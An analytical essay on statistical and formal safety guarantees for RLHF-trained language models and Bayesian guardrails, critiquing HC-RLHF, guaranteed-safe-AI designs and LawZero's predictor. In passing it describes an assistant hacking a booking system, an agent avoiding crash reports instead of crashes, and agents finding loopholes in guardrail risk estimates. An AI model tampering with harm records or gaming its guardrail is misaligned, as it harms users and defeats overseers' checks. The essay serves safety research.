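High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), a method by Chittepu and colleagues, adds a statistical test to an earlier method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Safe RLHF* (2023). The language model answers prompts that were not used in its training, and a learned cost model scores the answers. Using new prompts helps protect against the model passing by luck, but the same cost model also guided the training, so the test can miss the cost model's errors.

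In Safe RLHF, annotators rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply may rank as more helpful and a refusal as less harmful. The helpfulness rankings are used to train one network, the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings to train another, the cost model. The language model is then trained to raise its average reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. The penalty on cost increases while the average is over the limit and decreases while it is under.

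HC-RLHF works as follows:

1. Train a reward model and a cost model on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the language model for high reward, on condition that average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, where τ is the limit, set at zero or below.
4. Have the trained model answer the test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost with a t-test.
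5. Return the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", as other Seldonian algorithms do.

The condition in step 3 is deliberately strict because training tries many versions of the model on the same prompts. With batches of 32 answers and 4,000 test prompts, the formula for K gives about 0.97, so the average cost must be almost one standard deviation below the limit. The test itself is much less strict, since at δ = 0.1 its bound is only 0.02 standard deviations above the observed average.

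### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for whatever the algorithm returns. An earlier line in the paper defines g:

g = E[C(x, y)] − τ

C(x, y) is the cost model's score for answer y to prompt x, and the expectation is over prompts and the language model's answers. "Safe" therefore means that the average score from this particular cost model is at most τ.

"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, so the guarantee can fail only if the algorithm returns an unsafe model, meaning one with g above zero. That model must have passed the test, so the upper bound on g was zero or less, which is below the true g. A valid bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ. The t-test bound is valid because the test prompts are independent, each score has the right expected value, and the average of thousands of scores is close to normally distributed.

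This argument is sound, apart from a slip in the printed algorithm, which compares the bound on the raw scores with zero instead of τ. The slip makes no difference when τ is zero but makes the test too lenient when τ is negative.

The proof makes no reference to human judgement of harm. Every step would still hold if C were an answer's word count and τ were 200. The theorem would then guarantee, with the same confidence, that the average length of answers is at most 200 words.

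### The evidence

| Test | Runs | Judge of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at τ = 0 and δ = 0.1 | 30 | Learned cost model | No failures |
| Limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 | One per limit | Learned cost model | HC-RLHF met all five, Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12 |
| Comparison with Safe RLHF on 100 prompts | One model from each method | GPT-4 | HC-RLHF won 46%, tied 25%, lost 29% |

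The first result supports the theorem. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time. But Chittepu and colleagues drew the training sets by resampling the same data, so the trials were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test and was safe by the cost model's standard, so the algorithm would have returned the same 30 models without the test. The experiment therefore does not show how well the test rejects unsafe candidates.

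The second result comes from one run per limit, so it can't establish a failure rate for either method. It does show that Safe RLHF can miss its target without any warning to users.

The third test used a judge other than the cost model (gpt-4o-mini, according to the paper's appendix). HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF by 46 to 29, but a gap at least that wide would occur about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally harmless. With a second language model as judge, HC-RLHF won 49% of comparisons and lost 33%. These results suggest that HC-RLHF produces somewhat less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, but a comparison can't show whether either model's average harm is below a limit.

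No person judged the answers in any of these tests. Dai and colleagues, however, had people label their models' answers, and the share labelled harmful fell from 53% before safety training to 2.45% after three rounds. This is direct evidence about human judgements, but it comes without a guarantee.

### Where zero harm lies

HC-RLHF's guarantee has a further gap because Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding an arbitrary amount k(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x gives a new cost model that fits every comparison exactly as well as the old one, so collecting more comparisons would not help us choose between them. But the average cost changes by the average of k(x). If a language model has an average cost of −1, adding 2 to every score raises the average to +1. The language model then fails the test at τ = 0, although neither its answers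 nor the human data have changed.

The amount k(x) can also differ between prompts. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so we cannot tell from their comparisons whether the worst pancake recipe is more harmful than the vaguest bomb-making instructions. The guarantee is nevertheless based on scores averaged across such prompts.

Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting a second kind of data. Their annotators also label each answer as harmful or harmless, and it counts as harmless only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. The cost model has to predict these labels too:

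P(annotator labels y harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C(x, y)))

Adding k(x) would change this prediction, so the labels fix the zero point. Annotators are equally likely to label an answer with a cost of 0 harmful or harmless, and they would label an answer with a cost of 2.2 harmful 90% of the time.

Chittepu and colleagues use the comparisons without the labels. They say the label terms artificially inflate the scores of harmful answers and deflate those of harmless ones. Yet they keep zero as the limit in their main test and classify answers that score above zero as harmful. Their appendices describe no step that recentres the scores.

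Something in the training must still determine where zero falls. HC-RLHF generally uses the settings from Safe RLHF, which added a small penalty on the square of each score in two of its three rounds. Since k(x) doesn't affect the fit to the comparisons, training a sufficiently flexible network would set k(x) to minimise this penalty, so the scores for each prompt would average zero over the training answers. A score of zero would then mean "as harmful as the average training answer to this prompt". If every training answer to a question about bombs contained instructions, the least detailed instructions would score below zero and count as safe.

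In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that their starting model had an average learned cost of about zero before any safety training. Such a penalty would tend to produce that average, but labels might have put zero in a similar place, because the answers from Dai and colleagues' starting model were also split almost evenly around their labelled zero. HC-RLHF's zero could therefore be roughly right, but the comparisons do not guarantee it. A stricter limit such as −12 leaves more room for error, though we cannot tell how much without labels.

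Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can outweigh labels. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the score of the most harmful of five safe answers might be pushed above zero. They count each label once, but in the loss function that Dai and colleagues print, every comparison includes the labels of both its answers. With that loss, the best-fitting score for a safe answer compared only with other safe answers is below zero.

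Pandit and colleagues give more worrying examples. In one, Safe RLHF's cost model classed a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". Their alternative, a classifier trained only on harmful and harmless labels, agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

### Averages and rare severe harms

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced this constraint with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) also defines safety for each answer individually.

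Suppose 90% of a model's answers have a harm score of −2 and 10% have a score of +10. The average is −0.8, and with 4,000 test prompts the upper bound would be about −0.7, so the model would pass at a threshold of τ = 0. Yet if annotators' labels set the zero point of the scale, practically every annotator would call the answers in that 10% harmful.

The scores also measure agreement better than severity. If nearly all annotators rank bomb-making instructions as more harmful than an insult, fitting the formula to their rankings requires a large gap between the two scores. Once the predicted agreement is close to 100%, widening the gap hardly improves the fit, even though the instructions could kill people and the insult could only offend them.

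*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* replaces the limit on the average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. It aims for the new model's cost to be no higher than the starting model's at every quantile, including the worst 5% or 1% of answers. Developers can give the worst quantiles more weight. However, training constrains the sum of the improvements and ignores any quantile where the new model is worse, so the aim is met only if no such quantiles remain. Chittepu and colleagues report that these quantiles typically almost disappear by the end of training.

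When the method put extra weight on the tail, the cost model classed 97% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The method doesn't include a held-out test with a stated confidence level, and it can't give weight to a severe harm that the cost model scores as mild.

### Annotators who disagree

In the Safe RLHF data, annotators agreed on safety 66.5% of the time. If every question had two possible answers and was equally hard, a typical annotator would have sided with the majority about 79% of the time. No model could then predict individual choices more accurately than that, so the cost models' accuracy of 74% to 76% at ranking answers would be close to the maximum. Separating harm from helpfulness improved agreement, which was 61.7% when annotators gave one overall preference.

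Pooling the annotators' labels still treats a divided group like one undecided person, as with the shared delivery account. Suppose 20% of annotators recognise a phrase as a slur against their group and always label it harmful, while the other 80% have never heard it and always label it harmless. The pooled data give a harm probability of 0.2, and so a cost of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. A language model that used the phrase in every answer would pass at τ = 0, although a fifth of the annotators would find every answer harmful.

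The Interconnects newsletter article *costs v rewards v preferences* compares fitting a single preference score to learning several reward functions at once without knowing which one is active. The usual justification for a single score is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences satisfying a few axioms can be represented by one utility function. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for preference data, because preferences drift, depend on context and have several dimensions.

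Dai and colleagues also selected and trained their annotators. About 200 people applied, and the 70 who stayed had matched at least 90% of the researchers' own answers in a test. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also means that the researchers' guidelines largely define "harmful", both in the labels and in any guarantee based on them.

### When the prompts change

Chittepu and colleagues warn that their assumption that the prompt distribution is stable can fail in practice, because language changes and some users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

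A small change in the mix of prompts can be enough to turn a pass into a fail. Suppose 1% of the test prompts are attacks, and the cost model scores the answers to them at 20 on average and the answers to all other prompts at −1. The overall average is −0.79, which is below zero, so the language model passes. If attacks rise above about 4.8% of prompts after release, the average goes above zero, even though neither the language model nor the cost model has changed.

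New prompts can also make the cost model less accurate. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly. In the second round, after researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the new cost model classified 84.5% correctly. The language model that wrote the answers had also changed, so the prompts may not explain the whole drop.

Safety training carries over to some unfamiliar prompts. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* tested models on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in their training. gpt-4o-mini rated Safe RLHF's answers less harmful than the starting model's in 68% of cases and more harmful in 12%. The methods that controlled the whole cost distribution also clearly beat the starting model, but their results against Safe RLHF were mixed.

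### The case for certifying a proxy

A defender of HC-RLHF can reply that developers will train against a cost model anyway. Without a safety test, they might not know whether the finished model meets the limit they set, as Safe RLHF's results at −9 and −12 show. HC-RLHF can also return no model, which gives developers a reason to collect more data or keep the old model.

The theorem also separates sampling error from the question of whether the cost model's scores match people's judgements. It deals only with sampling error, so researchers can study the other question separately. The proof would work just as well if people scored the test answers.

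This is a good defence of the method, but it gives the percentage only a modest role. With 4,000 prompts, sampling error was small, so a plain average would have been almost as informative as the upper bound. The strict condition used in training probably does more to keep harm scores low. A certified proxy is still better than an uncertified one, as long as users don't take "90% confidence" to mean a 90% chance that the model is harmless.

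In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) propose an algorithm with a more ambitious goal, which is to use preference data to give high-confidence guarantees about a policy's performance when nobody knows the true reward function. Thomas and Niekum also co-wrote the HC-RLHF paper.

### Guarantees without a learned cost model

Much work from 2026 still relies on learned costs. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm scores from a public cost model in the Beaver series, from the Safe RLHF project. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates each answer.

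Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate the effect of each training step directly from people's judgements, without fitting a cost model. They prove that training approaches the best policy that meets the harm limit. Comparisons are not enough for this, so people must also judge whether individual conversations are harmful. Those judgements fix the zero point, much as Safe RLHF's labels do.

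Their guarantee allows policies to break the limit during training. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove the stronger result that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs meets the limits, including the slightly altered policies it tries when choosing its next step. The algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe, and its objective includes the logarithm of the remaining safety margin, which falls steeply as the margin approaches zero. It also uses a cautious estimate of the margin and keeps each step small enough to use up at most half of it.

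Both methods assume a known formula that connects harm to people's answers. Misjudging everyone's consistency by the same factor would rescale the margins but not change which policies meet the limit. But the slur in the earlier example would still count as acceptable under the Bradley–Terry formula, with a margin of 1.39.

Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on a language model with 3 billion parameters, training only a small add-on with eight trainable numbers and freezing the rest. In three runs, the estimated margin never fell below 0.025, while 44% of the policies produced by Liu and colleagues' method broke the limit. But their cautious method was less helpful, scoring 2.74 compared with 2.94.

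This experiment used simulated annotators. A Beaver cost model supplied the harm scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned them into answers, so the assumption about how people choose was true by construction. With 256 annotators per question, a full run of 300 steps used about 157 million judgements.

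## Can guarding against every plausible hypothesis replace knowing the right one?

Chen and colleagues' safety limits held for simulated annotators who followed the formula that the algorithm assumed. Developers who don't know which formula real people follow could list several and block any action that looks too harmful under even one of them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows when this caution gives a guarantee.

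The method is like consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote can miss a danger that only this member foresees. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member estimates, the true probability can't be higher.

Theories differ in plausibility, so the method ranks them by posterior probability and drops the least plausible. A theory here is a complete account of how the data arise. If the data are human choices, each theory includes a reward function and a model of choice, and the list can contain several of each. A theory stays in the set if

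its posterior probability ≥ α × (total posterior probability of this theory and all those ranked above it)

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the most probable theory remains, and lower cut-offs let in more. A guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action, blocks the action if any theory in the set gives it a probability of harm above some limit C.

Suppose that one theory on the list is true and that its prior probability is p. The main result is that if α < δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

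true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

The data may depend on earlier actions, as when a system learns from journeys it planned itself. Although the method uses a posterior, its guarantee is a confidence bound. It holds whichever theory is true, provided that theory has enough prior weight, not just on average over the prior.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

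The proof follows a quantity W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. W starts at 1/p and rises whenever the data make the true theory look less plausible. By Bayes' rule, an observation z changes it as follows:

new W = W × (average probability of z over all theories) / (probability of z under the true theory)

The average weights each theory by its current posterior probability. To find the expected new W, multiply by the probability of z under the true theory, which generates the data, and add up over every possible z. The true theory's probability cancels, and the averages add up to at most 1, so

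expected new W ≤ W

A supermartingale is a process that never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a positive supermartingale has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ × p. If α is lower than that, the true theory is always in the set, and the guardrail always takes that theory's harm estimate into account. Ville's inequality also limits the gambler's capital in Tangri and Calliess's betting test.

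This works even if the posterior doesn't settle on the truth, so it helps when several reward functions explain the data equally well. The argument applies to any quantity a theory determines, including a policy's loss. When the customer's trips left open whether β was 1 or 0.5, two teams with different priors arrived at loss limits of 115 and 231. With α = 0.01, both teams would keep both values in the set and report 231.

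### What a low cut-off costs

If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 0.01, α must be below one in a hundred million. Up to a hundred million equally probable theories could then pass the cut-off, and a high harm estimate from any one of them would block an action.

Even a theory that answers only 20 yes-or-no questions about a person has a prior weight of about one in a million if the prior treats both answers to each question as equally likely. With 100 questions, the weight is below one in 10³⁰. Developers can't calculate a cut-off low enough to include the true theory, because they would have to know which theory is true to look up its prior weight. They can only choose α and δ and state that the guarantee covers theories with a prior weight above α/δ.

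A better proof would not remove this limitation. Bengio and colleagues construct a case where the true theory gives an event a probability of δ, a rival theory gives it a probability of 1, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If the event happens and the true theory's prior probability p is small, its posterior probability drops to about δ × p and stays there.

Low cut-offs also admit absurd theories that no data can rule out. For example, one theory is that the customer prefers the faster route but usually picks the one they like less. This mirror-image theory predicts the same choices as the ordinary theory that the customer prefers the safer route and usually picks it, so observing more trips won't change its weight. If the prior gives it a weight of one in a million, it stays in the set when α is one in a hundred million. If harm means sending the customer by the route they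 like less, the safer route is harmful under the mirror-image theory and the faster route is harmful under the ordinary one, so the guardrail blocks both.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. So for any action, a set that keeps every explanation of the behaviour will include some under which that action is harmful. For the guardrail to allow anything, the prior must push the absurd explanations below the cut-off, which requires assumptions about what people are likely to want.

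Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. This could work, but only because the developers have decided in advance that what the mentor does is harmless.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. Each arm has 10 yes-or-no features that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the threshold near the average reward of a typical best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous.

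The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely, so a 99% guarantee requires α to be below about one in 100,000. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns each and compared several guardrails.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Set of theories, α close to 0 | Blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward |
| Set of theories, middling α | Roughly like using the posterior average |
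| Set of theories, α close to 1 | Rarely blocked anything, so explosions were frequent |
| Posterior average of the harm estimates | No explosions at a low limit C, frequent explosions at higher ones |
| Harm probability under the true theory | Almost no explosions at a low C, many at C = 0.1 |

The last guardrail has an unfair advantage because it uses the hidden list, yet it still fails at C = 0.1. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion. Accurate risk estimates for single actions don't keep the total risk low unless the limit takes into account the number of actions.

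In a second test, the agent chose arms at random, and the researchers checked how often the set's highest estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a 50% chance of causing harm, the highest estimate was usually too low at large α. The less dangerous actions raised the overall rate, much as average coverage over customers hid the failures for the most cautious ones.

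The experiment shows how much performance the agent loses by being cautious when its set of theories is complete. The hidden list was always one of the agent's 1,024 candidates, and the agent knew exactly which rewards would cause an explosion.

### When the truth is not on the list

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what happens to the posterior when the prior excludes the truth. The coin is fair, but the only theories considered are that it lands heads 75% of the time and that it lands heads 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the first theory by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The posterior never settles, and repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty in one theory and then in the other.

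Now suppose that heads counts as harm, the prior odds are even and α is just below 0.01. If either theory were true, the bound would hold at all times with a probability of at least 98%. But the coin is fair. Once tails lead by five, the posterior probability of the 75% theory is 0.4%, which is below α, so the theory leaves the set. The guardrail then reports a 25% chance of harm when the real chance is 50%. Tails reach a lead of five within the first 100 tosses about 62% of the time, and are certain to reach it eventually.

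Adding hypotheses can restore the guarantee. For the customer who cares a lot about safety, 400 trips produced odds of 18,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the developers had included a third hypothesis, that the customer cares a lot about safety but is half as consistent as they first assumed. It predicts the safer route on 75% of trips. Even with a prior weight of one in a thousand, it would be ahead by more than ten million to one after the same 400 trips.

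The developers have to include the right reward function in their list, though. A reward function that depends on an unlisted feature, such as driving past a school, has a prior probability of zero, so no cut-off is low enough to include it. Continuous priors like Brown and Niekum's raise a more technical difficulty, because they give every exact set of reward weights a probability of zero. To apply the theorem, developers would have to replace the continuum with a grid, and the person's true weights would almost certainly lie between the grid points.

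### Harm that occurs and harm that is recorded

Even a complete list of plausible hypotheses can leave an important ambiguity. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that differ only in whether the harm variable means that harm occurred or that someone recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative odds never change. If the recording fails, the data follow the theory about recorded harm, and the other theory loses probability, perhaps a great deal.

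A delivery system that learns from crash reports could reduce reports by driving more safely, or by driving where crashes go unreported. Approval has the same weakness, since the user in Dragan's example didn't know that the assistant had hacked the booking system and so would have recorded no harm.

A low cut-off α gives some protection. As α approaches zero, so does the probability that either theory drops out of the set while the recording works. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But once the recording has failed, that theory may drop out of the set.

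The argument also assumes that the records start out accurate. If most annotators have never recognised a certain slur, their labels were wrong from the beginning. Developers could add a theory in which annotators overlook some harms, but the labels alone wouldn't reveal which ones.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that includes this guardrail. Each design has a world model that predicts how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the Bayesian guardrail, the theories are the world model, the harm variable is the specification, and the comparison with the limit C is the verifier.

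The framework ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Low on the scale | High on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | A simplified model with a proof that it is sound under the laws of physics |
| Specification | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | A complete encoding of everything people might want |
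| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A guarantee can be strong in one part and weak in another. HC-RLHF, for example, has a sound statistical test but uses a learned cost model as its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues are wary of learned specifications because human data is ambiguous, reward learning is sensitive to assumptions about people, and learned reward models are hard to interpret. They conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can supply reliable specifications.

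### Objections to the world model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs apply only to simplified representations of the world. The Perseverance Mars lander's software came with a guarantee that it would run as designed, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land safely.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that an inexact model can support a guarantee if it errs only on the side of caution. For instance, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. While the system is running, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with observations and switch to a more conservative policy if they diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least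 makes them explicit.

They suggest treating human behaviour in the same cautious way. The world model would allow a range of behaviour instead of assigning a probability to each choice, and the verifier would have to check the whole range. Suppose the delivery company assumes only that β is between 0.5 and 5, and the customer takes the safer route 76% of the time in the long run. Then always taking the faster route loses at most 231 over 100 trips. This limit requires no prior and holds for any β in the range. But extending the range down to 0.01 raises the limit to about 11,500, and allowing every positive β removes it.

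Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the framework, doubts that anyone can build models that are both reliably cautious and informative. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that some of the biological proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

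That last objection seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can detect that the model is wrong. But errors about human intent are harder to detect than errors about temperature, which a thermometer can measure. A monitor can check a predicted preference only against behaviour, and a wrong reward function can predict behaviour perfectly.

Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation or feedback. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer also needs to know how the risk would change if visibility got worse during a journey, which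 can't be determined from that correlation alone.

Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out over a large group. Ammann also doesn't think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates. These limits exclude many of the systems for which developers need a learned model of intent.

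### Objections to the specification

Critics also doubt that a formal specification can capture what people mean by safety. Even a small gap matters if a capable system searches for outputs that satisfy the wording but not the intention. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young considers the limits fundamental and shows that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

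Ammann answers that a specification doesn't have to describe everything people want. It can list conditions to avoid, or require only that a backup controller can always bring the system back to safety. Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA. A biosafety board would list the sequences it judges safe, and a checker would let the machine make only those. Engineers would then need to prove only that the checker enforces the list, not that the listed sequences are safe.

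This division of labour works when people can write down what they want. If the delivery customer says "never drive past the school", engineers can turn the instruction into a rule and prove that the route planner follows it, without having to infer the customer's dislike of that route from 100 trips. But they can't tell from such a rule how many extra minutes the customer would accept for a given reduction in crash risk.

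### What proofs of software show

AI is making the verifier easier to build, at least for software. Researchers had already verified some important programs, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, but this took a lot of human labour. Ammann reports that language models' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving, rose from 26% to 63% in one year. Ammann thinks that if AI can automate much of the work, verified software could plausibly end the contest between hackers who find bugs and defenders who fix them.

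Programmers can state many of the relevant properties exactly. For example, they might want a proof that a program never crashes with a memory error. What counts as a memory error doesn't depend on who is using the program, so nobody has to infer the specification from human behaviour.

An AI system could also write a machine-checked proof of HC-RLHF's theorem, or of the delivery system's loss calculation. That would rule out mistakes in the algebra, such as the slip in HC-RLHF's printed algorithm. But the proof would not show that the cost model's scores match real harm or that β is right. Dickson argued that AI would help with proving theorems, but that many of the greatest difficulties arise earlier, in modelling and specification.

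### LawZero's predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the probability of statements about the world and has no goals of its own. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a customer said they liked a route, the system would treat the statement as an observation and would still have to infer whether they liked it. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes this as a way to ask what the AI believes instead of what a human would say.

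The distinction addresses the gap between recorded and actual harm, but the system may still infer the hidden facts incorrectly. The 2026 paper assumes that with enough data and computation, statements about hidden facts will take on their intended meaning, and it recommends testing this assumption in any real system.

The predictor can also serve as a guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the estimated probability of a specified harm too far above the probability with no answer. Unlike the 2024 method, this guardrail uses the posterior probability of harm rather than the highest estimate from any plausible theory. A theory with a weight of one in a million can then add at most one in a million to the estimated probability, so absurd theories no longer make the guardrail block every answer. But a true theory with the same low weight also has little influence.

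The paper's main theorem concerns training. It limits the chance of producing a dangerous predictor to

C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a predictor had to misjudge 10,000 separate questions, each with an independent probability of 1%, the chance would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The researchers offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the chance could be as high as 1%. Nobody can compute C or R directly in practice.

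The theorem also uses "dangerous" in a special sense, to mean a predictor whose use would raise the probability of harm too much according to the ideal posterior. If that posterior leaves out a hazard, a predictor that also leaves it out counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior includes the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

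People must still decide which harm the guardrail should prevent. The 2026 paper says that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It argues that an imperfect definition is good enough here because the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis. However, an agent that proposes actions to the guardrail can also optimise against the definition. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that such an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimates.

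## How should doubt about the model change the stated risk?

Guarding against every theory on a list gives no protection if the right theory isn't on it. Developers can't rule that out, but they can estimate how likely it is and adjust the stated risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out how to do this for scientific reports about possible catastrophes. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

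P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

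The formula applies equally to a model of intent. Suppose the delivery company has a guarantee that a customer's probability of serious harm is 0.001. Its developers think that their model of intent is adequate with probability 0.9, and that the probability of harm is 0.1 if it isn't. The overall risk is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009 + 0.0100 = 0.0109

or about eleven times the stated figure. The developers could try to reduce it in several ways.

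| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0109 |
| Tighten the guarantee from 0.001 to one in a million | 0.0100 |
| Raise the probability of an adequate model from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.0020 |
| Cut the harm under an inadequate model from 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.0019 |

A thousandfold improvement in the guarantee removes only 8% of the risk, because nearly all of it comes from the second term.

Doubt about the model matters less when the stated confidence is modest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is adequate. A limit on loss stated with 95% confidence holds 95% of the time if the model is adequate and half the time if it isn't. Overall, the limit holds 90.5% of the time, close to the stated figure. But if the developers raise the stated confidence to 99.999%, the overall figure rises only to about 95%.

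### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The general theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may be inadequate, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. If calculation errors are independent of the other two,

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

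Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

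They ask whether a theory or model is adequate rather than correct, because a false theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, can still be good enough for many purposes. Models of intent should be judged the same way. Skalse and Abate expect every realistic behavioural model to be somewhat wrong, so the probability that one is exactly right is close to zero, but it may still be accurate enough for a particular bound.

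For a model of intent, the theory includes the assumption that people have stable preferences that a reward function can express. The model includes the features, the prior and β, and the calculation includes the sampler and the algebra. If the probabilities that the theory, model and calculation are sound are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.98, their product is about 0.90 and the overall risk is 0.0106. A machine-checked proof that removed every calculation error would lower the risk to 0.0088.

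Adequacy also depends on the policy. If training selected the policy because the model scores it highly, the 0.9 should be lower and the second 0.1 probably higher.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their method on the risk that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collider in New York State would create "strange matter" that converted the whole planet. Physicists had put the probability of this below two in a billion per year of operation, based on how often cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

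The argument did contain a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected bound, which also used other physicists' analysis, was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The case shows that experts can miss an important flaw, and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

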